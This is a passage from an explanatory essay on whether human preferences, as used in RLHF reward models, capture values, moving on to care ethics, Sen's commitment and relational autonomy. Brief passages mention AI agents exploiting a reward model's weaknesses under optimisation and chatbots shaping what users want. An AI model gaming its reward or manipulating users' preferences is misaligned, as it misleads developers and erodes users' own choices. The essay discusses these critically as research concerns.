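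Fixing β at 1 is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the possibility that someone usually picks A despite preferring B, but it also treats any regular mistake as a preference. If someone smokes every day while trying to quit, the algorithm will infer that they want to smoke.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming resource rationality instead. An algorithm would then treat people as doing their best with limited time and attention, and would give more weight to decisions they had thought about for longer. This assumption rules out people who aim to fail, and might explain some of the smoker's behaviour as habit. But Skalse and Abate warn that no behavioural model will be completely accurate. A better model therefore helps only if small errors in it don't lead to large errors in the reward function.

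### What comparisons leave out

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues could also answer that two clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip but discarded the comparisons that contractors couldn't make. The reward model still scored both clips in those pairs, and so ranked them. The data therefore left out any gaps in the contractors' preferences, even though the contractors could report them.

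The formula also requires a person's choice probabilities to be consistent with each other. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the two utility differences add up to 2, so they should pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of utilities can reproduce a cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, points out that people sometimes have such preferences because different features matter most in different comparisons.

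Developers usually combine choices from many people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the standard formula then assumes these people share the same underlying preferences. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators would always choose answer A, and the other 27 would always choose B. The reward model would treat them like one person who slightly prefers A but wavers. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, developers can't identify the different types of annotator from comparisons of two answers, and would need rankings of at least three. It may also matter who the 27 are, since people's social position can affect what they notice.

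Choices depend on beliefs as well as values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, and someone who expects mistakes should prefer the longer one, even though both want it to arrive quickly and safely. Dandekar and colleagues found in a study that changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. The standard formula attributes the whole difference to rewards. If annotators overestimate the car, they may train it to take a road it can't handle.

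### Preferences and reasons

Even a perfect behavioural model would only reveal preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are an inadequate representation of what people value.

Some of a person's values may have no common measure. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good, and a reward function can't represent this "preferential gap". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose alternatives, such as giving each option a separate score for each value. An AI assistant could then recognise that the choice was hard instead of settling it with an arbitrary exchange rate between the values.

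People also usually have reasons for their preferences, such as finding one answer more honest, kinder or funnier than another. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, people first evaluate options using several such concepts, then weigh the results against each other as far as they can, and then decide. An AI that learns only the resulting preference doesn't learn the evaluations and weighing that produced it.

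This can cause mistakes in new situations. Suppose two annotators both prefer a short answer to a long one, the first because the long answer contains an error and the second because it is long. If someone corrects the error, the first annotator may change their mind, but the second won't. The annotators' original choices don't reveal this difference. The objection is weaker if developers build the reward model from a language model, which may already have a rough grasp of concepts such as honesty, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model can use many concepts to calculate a single score.

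People's preferences also change as they learn new facts and adapt to their circumstances. Sometimes people try to change what they value, for example by practising an art so that they will appreciate it more. Aiming at informed preferences allows for new facts, but it doesn't help when someone's values have changed, since the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI systems. In that case, a developer who measures only whether users get what they want can't tell whether the system respects their choices or has taught them to want what it offers.

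Preferences also depend on other people. A parent wants their child to do well, and someone may follow a norm because they think it is right. A modeller can include some of this by making one person's utility depend on another's:

*U*(parent) = parent's own comfort + 0.8 × *U*(child).

If something raises the child's utility by 10, the parent will give up as much as 8 units of comfort for it. This model improves on one in which the parent cares only about comfort, but Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment suggests that it still leaves out commitment.

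Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In these tasks, people are usually willing to trade quality against price, or comfort against time, and an AI that gets the trade-off slightly wrong won't do much damage. They object to using the same method for an assistant that helps someone across their whole life. They would instead align that assistant with norms suited to its role.

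### How common are these assumptions?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers assume about values. They started with four influential papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it.

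The table below gives some of their results and how often two readers of the same paper agreed. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Finding | Papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
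| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Describes values thinly, without their social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

When most papers get the same answer, two readers will often agree by chance. If each reader had labeled a random 79% of the papers as not defining values, they would have agreed about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), and the actual figure of 75.1% is not much higher. For the last two questions, readers agreed on only about half the papers, so the results are weak evidence of what the papers assume. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%.

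The question about static values was also flawed because readers were supposed to classify a paper as static if it didn't explain how values change, so a paper could count as static without mentioning the subject. Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who trains AI on preferences is committed to believing that values are static and individual, but this doesn't follow. A team that fits a reward model to one set of choices needs those choices to remain a good guide while the system is in use, but it can still believe that values change over a lifetime.

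The findings on preferences and utility maximisation are more reliable, but they partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. The four starting papers helped establish the practice of training AI on human preferences, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use that approach. The review is good evidence about this branch of alignment research up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about other branches or later work.

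### Do annotators have preferences to report?

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political question a few months apart, many gave almost random answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that developers should check whether annotations express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

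Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in a dataset called PRISM in which the same person scored an identical exchange differently by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real preference and classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For instance, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a genuine view that was still forming.

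These proportions apply only to annotations that were already inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person in PRISM rated near-identical exchanges, 20% of the pairs of scores differed by 15 points or more. Many of the other pairs may have reflected stable preferences.

Inconsistency does not always average out. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, and the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement for 18.6% of requests. The selection of annotators therefore matters, but the consistent ones are not necessarily right, since someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

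Scores out of 100 may also overstate the problem for comparisons. An annotator who scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 50 and 30 on Tuesday, still prefers the first answer. If people with no preference choose at random, the Boltzmann formula will treat the two answers as equally good, which may do little harm.

People without a preference do more harm if they all lean the same way. Suppose they pick the longer answer 73% of the time because it looks more thorough. With β fixed at 1, the formula assigns the longer answer an extra unit of utility, and training makes the chatbot more long-winded. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this bias towards length among the method's known difficulties.

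Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions and varying their wording to find out which answers are stable. But these checks won't catch annotators who consistently interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Developers could detect this by asking annotators how they understood the word, or reduce it by writing clearer instructions.

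### Is the approximation good enough?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a model of human choice doesn't have to be true to be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process. It recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and the behaviour it leads to, without treating its scores as absolute utilities. The plain formula predicts that people will almost never get an obvious comparison wrong, so Christiano and colleagues took a similarly pragmatic approach and added an assumption that contractors answer at random 10% of the time.

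Agents learned most of the tasks the researchers tried from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, without seeing the game's score or any other built-in reward. On some tasks, they did better than agents trained on the real reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, even though it was unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip.

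RLHF has since become a standard part of training chatbots. Lambert reports that it generalises across subjects far better than training a model to imitate example answers, and that developers can't easily get the best performance without it. So people's comparisons must contain a lot of useful information, even if some annotators have no real preferences and the formula misdescribes how the others choose.

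This success is weaker evidence that reward models capture people's values. Lambert says that training on preferences is largely about style, including subtle qualities that are hard to measure. Other stages teach models to follow instructions and to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. A reward model can teach a chatbot to be warm and clear even if that reward model would be a poor guide to whether someone should emigrate.

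*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) calls preference data highly effective, but argues that training on comparisons can fail to improve a model, or even make it much worse, however well developers collect them. One difficulty is that a comparison doesn't directly show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose that shortening a model's replies makes nine out of ten slightly better but removes a vital warning from the tenth. Annotators who notice the difference every time will prefer the shorter reply in nine comparisons out of ten, even though the missing warning may matter more than all nine improvements.

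Small errors in a reward model also become more serious as an AI gets better at maximising its score, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be one the model overrates. Developers therefore limit how far they optimise for the score. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training also helped, because it stopped agents from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. This works if people's standards stay the same while the agent changes, as they presumably do when people judge a backflip. If *Constructive Alignment* is right, talking to a chatbot every day may change people's standards, and their feedback would then partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

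## Can a utility function represent care and commitment?

A modeller can make a parent's utility rise and fall with their child's, but many feminist philosophers and social scientists doubt that caring for someone amounts to this. Their usual target is rational choice theory, which explains social behaviour as the result of individuals choosing what they prefer. *Feminist Critiques of the Separative Model of Self* (England and Kilbourne, 1990) lists four assumptions that most sociological versions of the theory share with mainstream economics: people are selfish, nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, tastes come from outside the model and don't change, and people are rational. England and Kilbourne argue that each assumption depends on a "separative" model of the self, in which firm boundaries divide a person from everyone else. The alternative is a self with emotional connections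 to others.

### The separative self

The idea comes partly from feminist psychology. Driscoll and Krook (2012), in *Feminism and rational choice theory*, explain that England relied on Nancy Chodorow and Carol Gilligan, who held that men learn to see themselves as autonomous and women through their ties to others. If so, a theory that starts from a separative self describes some people in some societies while claiming to describe everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999) adds that economic man seems never to be born or raised. He already has a set of desires and the skills to pursue them, and he never grows frail.

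England's objections to the four assumptions belong at different levels of the model:

| Assumption | Objection | Where the assumption sits |
|---|---|---|
| People are selfish | People also act from altruism and for others' approval | Interpretation or application |
| Nobody can compare utilities | Empathy helps people judge how others feel | Interpretation |
| Tastes are fixed | Tastes change as people deal with one another | Application |
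| People are rational | People often lack the information or mental capacity to calculate correctly | Partly the axioms |

The axioms don't provide a way to compare two people's utilities, but they don't rule it out. A theorist who concludes that comparison is impossible must also assume that choices are the only evidence of what goes on in someone's mind. People who live together use other evidence all the time, such as a tired voice or an untouched meal. Developers who fit one reward model to many annotators' choices treat the annotators' utilities as if they shared a scale, usually without defending the comparison.

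The axioms require consistent preferences, so the model does assume rationality in that sense, but they don't require people to be well informed. The complaint about mental capacity is fair when someone uses the model to predict behaviour, but it would apply to a hermit as much as to a mother, so its link to the separative self is weaker. Feminist philosophers make a closer link when they object to the old Western contrast between reason and emotion, which put men on the side of reason. That contrast isn't in the axioms either, since someone who decides everything out of love can satisfy all four.

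Two defenders of rational choice theory, Debra Friedman and Carol Diem, criticised the article in the same journal. According to England and Kilbourne's response, *Does Rational Choice Theory Assume a Separative Self?* (1990), Friedman and Diem agreed that a good theory should question all four assumptions. England and Kilbourne had claimed that theorists *generally* make them. That claim about theorists' habits could be true even if the axioms allow for altruism, and it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the axioms.

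### A daughter's choice

Defenders of the model still have a strong reply to the charge of selfishness, which is that a utility function can include anybody's welfare. Suppose a company in another city offers a woman a job, and her father, who lives near her, needs help every day. If *w* is her own welfare and *f* is her father's, her utility might be

*U* = *w* + *af*,

where *a* is the weight she gives to his welfare.

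| Option | *w* | *f* | *U* if *a* = 0.5 | *U* if *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 10 | 2 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Stay and care for him | 4 | 12 | 10 | 13.6 |

She stays if *a* is more than 0.6. The formula also predicts her choices in other situations. Say *a* is 0.8 and her father might get a place in a good care home, which would raise his welfare to 8 if she left. If the chance of a place is *p*, taking the job has an expected utility of 11.6 + 4.8*p*. She should take it once *p* is above about 42%. So an altruist can maximise expected utility, and a modeller's claim that she does can turn out to be wrong.

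The weight of 0.8 depends on the units in which we measure her father's welfare. If the units were half the size, his scores would double and the same choices would give a weight of 0.4. The weight therefore doesn't mean that she cares four-fifths as much about him as about herself. To give it that meaning, we would need a common scale for his welfare and hers, so we face the problem of comparing utilities again when we try to say how altruistic she is.

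This reply becomes empty if a preference is just a choice. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) points out that anyone consistent will then appear to maximise their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, and another who pushes someone else onto it. If both are self-interested because each did what he most wanted to do, the term no longer distinguishes between them.

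It is therefore easy to find a utility function that fits the daughter's choice, as it was for the twitching robot. The extra terms are useful if they help us understand why she stays or predict what she would do if something changed.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways concern for others can affect what people do. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects your own, as when hearing about torture makes you sick. In commitment, hearing about torture doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen considers action from sympathy egoistic in one important sense, because the sympathetic person shares in the other's pleasure and pain, so helping may increase the helper's own utility.

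Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in whether the person expects to benefit. Suppose a daughter promised her father that she would never leave him on his own. If she stays because of the promise, she acts from commitment, even if staying also makes her happier. Someone who acts from sympathy, meanwhile, need not be trying to maximize their own welfare.

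Peacock also points out that sympathy, in Sen's sense, requires knowing how the other person is doing. If the care home sent the daughter cheerful reports while her father was miserable, her relief wouldn't count as sympathy, because it would depend on a false belief and not on his welfare. A utility function can represent this distinction. If her utility depends only on how she feels about her father, she should welcome a plan to deceive her this way, but the plan has no appeal if her utility depends on how he actually is.

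A utility function can include the promise too. Give the daughter a weight of 0.5 for her father's welfare, and add a term *c* for keeping her word. Staying is now worth 10 + *c*, against 11 for the job, so she stays if *c* is more than 1. A daughter who made no promise but gives her father's welfare a weight of 0.8 would also stay. An algorithm that inferred their values from this one choice couldn't tell them apart. But if their fathers told them to go, the first daughter would be free of her promise and take the job, while the second would stay because her father still needs her. A modeller can make *c* drop to zero when the father releases her, but to know that this is the right change, the modeller has to know that *c* represents a promise, which can't be learned from its value alone.

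Adding up the terms also means that a large enough gain in her own welfare can outweigh the promise. If *c* is 3, staying is worth 13, and she will leave for any job that raises her own welfare above 12. Some promises work this way, but others stop people from considering the offer at all. A modeller could represent these by ranking options first by the promise and then by everything else. That ordering violates the continuity axiom, as the lexical priority for shutdown instructions did.

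Norms of politeness cause a different difficulty. In a story of Sen's, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the smaller one, of course. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he has the apple he would have chosen. If choices reveal preferences, this is a good argument. But the first boy's annoyance makes sense if he would have taken the small apple out of politeness while wanting the large one.

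*Sen's Apples* treats this as commitment to a social norm. We can fit it into a utility function by distinguishing getting the small apple after choosing first from getting it because the other boy grabbed the large one. The same kind of redescription made people's answers to Allais's gambles consistent with a utility function. But the norm that whoever chooses first should leave the better item explains the boy's annoyance and also predicts what he would do with two slices of cake, which a list of utilities for apples doesn't predict.

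### Reasons for "us"

Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, points out that economists use the concept of preference for three purposes: to explain behaviour, to define welfare and to say what is rational. Using one concept for all three can hide a sacrifice. The daughter who keeps her promise gives up 6 units of her own welfare, but if *c* is 3, her utility rises from 11 to 13. Someone who treated utility as a measure of her welfare would conclude that staying had made her better off and that nobody owed her any help.

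Anderson's own account of commitment starts from the fact that people often ask what *we* should do, as members of a family, a workplace or a country. Suppose the daughter has a brother, and each of them can spend weekends looking after their father. Each one's help raises his welfare by 6 and costs the helper 5, and both siblings give his welfare a weight of 0.5. The table shows the sister's utility first:

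| | Brother helps | Brother doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Sister helps | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Sister doesn't help | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever her brother does, the sister is better off by 2 if she doesn't help, and the same is true of him. If both reason this way, neither helps, and each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would each get if both helped. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though they both care about their father. Making people less selfish doesn't necessarily solve this kind of problem.

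If the siblings ask what they should do as a family, the answer is that both should help, which gives each a reason to do their part. Anderson argues that people must settle who they are before they can settle which principle it is rational to act on. Someone who identifies with the family will reason as a member of it.

We could try to produce the same behaviour with a different utility function. If the sister counted her brother's utility equally with her own, she would help, because her help costs her 2 and gives him 3. But she would help even if he never did, which is not what doing one's part usually means. We could also give each sibling a bonus of 3 for helping when the other helps. The sister would prefer to help if her brother does (4 against 3) and prefer not to if he doesn't (−2 against 0). This fits better, but it gives the siblings two stable outcomes, both helping and neither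 helping, and their utilities don't determine which they will reach.

Economists such as Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden have developed a theory of team reasoning, in which the group has a utility function and each member works out the best combination of actions for the group, then does their share. The four axioms allow this because they don't specify whether an agent is a person or a family. But a utility function can't explain why the sister sees herself as part of a "we", or why she might stop after her brother misses a few weekends.

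### Caring for one person in particular

Care ethics gives caring relationships a central place in morality. In her 2006 book on the subject, the philosopher Virginia Held argues that people who care for someone mostly want to sustain their relationship with that person, rather than to pursue their own interests or those of humanity in general. Their own interests are bound up with those of the person they care for.

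The daughter's formula leaves this out if its second term gives everyone's welfare the same weight. Her care raises her father's welfare by 10, so in that case she ought to leave him for a stranger whose welfare she could raise by 11. Giving each person a separate weight fixes this. If her father's weight is 0.8 and a stranger's is 0.05, she would leave her father only if she could raise the stranger's welfare by more than 160. She has a reason to look after her father that the man next door doesn't have, and philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. *Sen's Apples* connects them with commitment. The axioms don't require impartiality, so the model can accommodate care ethics on this point.

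It is harder to account for who does the caring. Suppose a hired nurse could also raise the father's welfare to 12. With a weight of 0.8, the job is now worth 19.6 and staying is still worth 13.6. Many daughters would take the job, and their fathers might be glad. If this daughter thinks her father should have her with him, we can add another term for her presence. The term measures how much her presence matters to her but doesn't explain why a skilled and friendly nurse can't replace her. To explain that, we would have to mention the history she shares with him. That history might also help us guess whether she would still visit if he no longer recognised her, which we can't infer from the size of the term.

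### When caring changes the carer

The philosopher Nel Noddings published one of the first full accounts of care ethics in 1984. In her account, a carer pays such close attention to another person (engrossment) that the carer's own motivation shifts towards what that person needs and is trying to do (motivational displacement). For example, a daughter who starts by dropping off her father's shopping may end up worrying about the tomatoes he is growing. Caring is complete only when the other person receives it in some way.

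Such changes are awkward for a theory that works with one utility function. Suppose the daughter gives her father's welfare a weight of 0.5 today, so she prefers the job by 11 to 10. She also knows that after a year of looking after him, she would enjoy it more and care more about how he was doing. Her own welfare from staying would rise from 4 to 6, and the weight from 0.5 to 0.8:

| | Take the job | Stay |
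|---|---|---|
| By today's preferences | 11 | 10 |
| By her preferences after a year of caring | 11.6 | 15.6 |

The axioms apply to each row separately and don't determine which row should guide the choice. A modeller could define a new utility function over whole lives, with "stays and becomes devoted to him" as one of the outcomes. But that function needs a rate of exchange between what she wants now and what she would come to want, and neither row provides one. McPherson (1984) identified this as the deeper difficulty for economics. Economists can easily add altruistic wants to their models, but they also assume that each person has a single, consistent ordering of preferences, and a great deal depends on that ordering remaining stable.

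The philosopher Rousse, who builds on Winograd and Flores, treats care as a set of skills that people can cultivate (*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, 2026). On this account, values arise from practising these skills, so they don't exist beforehand as fixed objects that an AI developer could elicit and encode.

One of the skills is receptivity, which means letting something strike you as important before you have calculated its utility, as people do when they fall in love. Another is putting a vague concern into words that others can share. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women recognise a common form of mistreatment at work and organise against it. A third is committing yourself without a guarantee of how things will turn out or how you will change. A fourth is coordinating with others by making requests and promises, and by putting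 things right when someone lets you down.

The daughter might use all of these. She notices that her father has stopped cooking, works out that he is lonely rather than ill, decides to stay without knowing for how long, and comes to an arrangement with her brother. She does much of the work of caring before anyone can write down her two options and their scores.

A defender of the standard model could say that the daughter is only discovering what she wanted all along, and that her informed preferences would already reflect it. That is plausible for some changes, such as learning that she likes cooking for two, but less so when she comes to want things for her father that had never crossed her mind. Her choices alone can't show which has happened, because discovering a preference and forming one may lead to the same behaviour.

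Rousse fears that AI systems that take over the work of caring will erode these skills. The account is conceptual and includes no measurements of whether people who use the skills less come to care less. Rousse also stresses that care is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as doctors care about their patients. Caring well requires further constraints, such as accountability to others and respect for their autonomy. An AI that supported every kind of care would therefore not necessarily be safe.

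### Objections to care ethics

Care ethicists have had to answer the charge that they neglect strangers. Noddings wrote in 1984 that she wasn't obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete that caring without abandoning people she was already obliged to care for. Critics found this parochial, since children without enough would get nothing if every family with plenty reasoned this way. Noddings later gave a larger role to "caring about" distant people, which she saw as a foundation for justice, and Held argues that a society needs both care and justice. These replies meet the objection, but they require people to weigh a stranger's needs against a relative's, and care ethics has no method for doing this.

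Other critics worry about the carers themselves. Women already do most unpaid care work, and praising them for their devotion may help keep them doing it. Noddings did allow carers to look after themselves, but largely so that they could go on caring. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, gave a better answer in 1999. She argued that someone who looks after a dependent person can't fully pursue their own interests, and so comes to depend on others too. Kittay compares what society owes carers to the work of a doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

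A similar criticism applies to the daughter's utility function. A larger weight on her father's welfare makes staying look better, whether that weight comes from love or from relatives who have told her since childhood that looking after him is her job. Theorists of relational autonomy try to work out when values formed under such influence are a person's own.

Gilligan's contrast between men's and women's moral thinking also led critics to accuse care ethicists of gender essentialism, the belief that women are carers by nature. In 2000, the psychologists Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined many studies and found that women used care-based reasoning more than men, but only by about 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random woman would score higher than a random man about 58% of the time.

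Most care ethicists can accept this finding. The political theorist Joan Tronto, for instance, connects care with the people who do it, who are often poor or from ethnic minorities as well as female. The finding weakens the claim that men and women grow up with very different kinds of self, but it doesn't make the separative self a sound general model, because men also have parents and grow old.

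### A feminist defence of rational choice theory

The philosopher Ann Cudd shares many of these concerns but thinks feminists should keep rational choice theory. The theory covers individual decisions, strategic interaction, and collective choice, and it doesn't specify what people want in any of these areas. Cudd argues that it can accommodate the feminist lessons that gender is a set of social meanings rather than a biological fact, and that power operates inside the home as well as in parliaments.

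Her best-known example shows how fair-minded people can keep an unfair system going. Larry and Lisa are equally talented, have no prejudices about gender and want one parent to stay at home with their children. Suppose he can earn $50,000 a year and she can earn $40,000, because employers pay women less. The family will have $10,000 more if Lisa is the one who stays at home, so she does. After several years out of work, she can earn even less, and she would lose more than Larry if they separated, which gives him more power in the marriage. Employers see that women are more likely to leave and so pay them less, which leaves the next couple with the same choice.

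Nobody in this story has to be selfish or irrational. On this explanation, the things to change are wages and childcare, and lecturing Larry and Lisa about their attitudes wouldn't help much. The explanation would also apply to the daughter if her brother earned more and the family asked which of them could better afford to stop working.

The model can also counter the charge that women are irrational. Driscoll and Krook describe a 1975 study in which the sociologist Kristin Luker asked why many women seeking abortions had not used effective contraception, although they knew about it and hadn't wanted to become pregnant. Luker proposed that they saw drawbacks to contraception and some benefits in pregnancy, and thought they were unlikely to conceive.

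Some feminist economists remain unconvinced by rational choice theory. Nelson (2009), in *Rationality and Humanity*, argues that economists greatly overrate its advantages, and that unconscious gender bias has kept them from examining how it can lead them to inadequate analysis. Driscoll and Krook's assessment helps explain why Cudd's example still works. The theory is most powerful in highly structured situations, where differences in people's constraints often explain more than differences in their preferences. The wage gap is such a constraint, and it is enough to explain why Lisa stays at home and Larry doesn't. But it doesn't show that staying at home is good for her, and an AI system that learned her preferences from that choice could easily mistake the effect of the wage gap for a preference for housework.

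## Is being autonomous the same as being independent?

Lisa stays at home because employers pay women less, and she might choose differently if wages were equal. Another woman might stay at home whatever she could earn, because she grew up believing that wives exist to serve their husbands. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference like the second woman's is really her own. They usually discuss this in terms of autonomy, which means governing oneself, or acting on one's own motives and values.

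### The self-sufficient chooser

Western thinkers have often conflated autonomy with not needing other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Aristotle considered self-sufficiency part of happiness, and Immanuel Kant excluded feelings, habits and personal circumstances from autonomous decisions. In the twentieth century, the psychologists Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers held that the most developed people are the most autonomous, and associated autonomy with not depending on others.

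Feminist philosophers criticize both this ideal and economic man for overlooking the fact that people become able to choose only because others raised them. Annette Baier called people "second persons" for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* adds the political objection that if people have to reject close relationships to count as autonomous, women who value those relationships lose the advantages of being considered autonomous. Sarah Hoagland rejected autonomy altogether as "a thoroughly noxious concept" because it encourages people to think that connecting with others limits them.

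Other feminists reply that Hoagland is really criticising independence. Someone who sells their car and relies on lifts from a neighbour becomes less independent, but may be living as they want. Someone whose family abandons them becomes more independent without choosing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes procedural independence, which concerns how people reflect on their desires, from substantive independence, which also requires that others don't constrain the desires and plans they form. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy requires substantive independence.

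### Endorsing your own desires

In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is about which first-order desires to have or act on. A smoker who wants to act on their desire to quit, but smokes anyway, isn't acting autonomously. On Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire they act on. This helps explain why we might hide the reluctant smoker's cigarettes but leave a contented smoker alone.

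Frankfurt's account doesn't require independence. It is neutral about where second-order desires come from, so someone can be autonomous while living by values they learned from their parents. But the same neutrality applies to the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in 1973. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. He doesn't defer to her in return. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him, apparently without reservations. On Frankfurt's account she is therefore autonomous, even if she endorses her role only because her society taught women to be subservient.

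Critics object that a hypnotist could implant a desire together with the wish to act on it, and the account would still count the victim as autonomous. They also object that if a first-order desire needs a second-order desire to endorse it, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt replied that the series ends when someone commits to a desire without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. That may stop the regress, but the Deferential Wife also meets this condition.

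Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, makes the case harder by stipulating that nobody threatens the wife and that she isn't just choosing the best of bad options. He accepts that few real marriages are like this. But if a woman defers because a divorce would ruin her, her situation restricts her, and we can object to that without deciding whether her values are her own.

### Relationships as causes and as parts of autonomy

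Theories of relational autonomy give relationships one of two roles. On causal accounts, relationships affect whether people develop the capacities they need to govern themselves, as when a good teacher helps someone learn to question what they hear. On constitutive accounts, some relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is. The philosopher Marina Oshana imagines two women who came to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one lives in a society that would let her leave. If autonomy depends only on their psychology, they are equally autonomous. A constitutive theorist can say that the woman who could leave is more autonomous.

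Most procedural accounts are causal. They require people to reflect on their desires in the right way, but they don't restrict what people may conclude. John Christman asks whether someone would feel alienated from a desire if they thought about how they came to have it, as the hypnotist's victim presumably would. Diana Meyers looks for skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. She thinks girls' upbringing may leave them good at making particular decisions but less able to decide what to do with their lives.

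Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, argues that the causal model makes threats to autonomy such as punishment or a lack of schooling easier to see than threats from the shared meanings people use to interpret their own lives. In an example she borrows from Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth, a man would find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father if everyone around him took the term as a euphemism for being unemployed, even though nobody had coerced him or damaged his ability to reason.

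Normative-competence accounts require agents to be able to recognise the standards that apply to their actions. In Susan Wolf's example, a sadistic tyrant raises his son JoJo to share his values. JoJo does what he wholeheartedly wants, but Wolf argues that he isn't free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Paul Benson proposed a version that doesn't depend on objective moral truths, but this makes it hard to say which standards an agent must recognise. He describes a successful and popular student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She is an expert at judging herself by the fashion industry's standards, so a critic who thinks she lacks competence has to explain why other standards count instead.

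Benson later argued that autonomy also requires a sense of one's own worth. He imagines a doctor who treats his excitable, passionate wife as mentally ill. She trusts him and the medical profession, so she stops believing she is competent to answer for her actions, although she can still reason well.

Strong substantive accounts of autonomy rule out some preferences, such as a preference for being a slave, because of their content. Critics object that this confuses governing yourself with governing yourself well. As Garnett points out, countries can govern themselves badly, so presumably people can too.

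Oshana's own account is constitutive, but doesn't restrict preferences in this way. She thinks an autonomous person has actual power over the important parts of their life. So a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he wishes he were back in prison, while a serf isn't, even if he is content.

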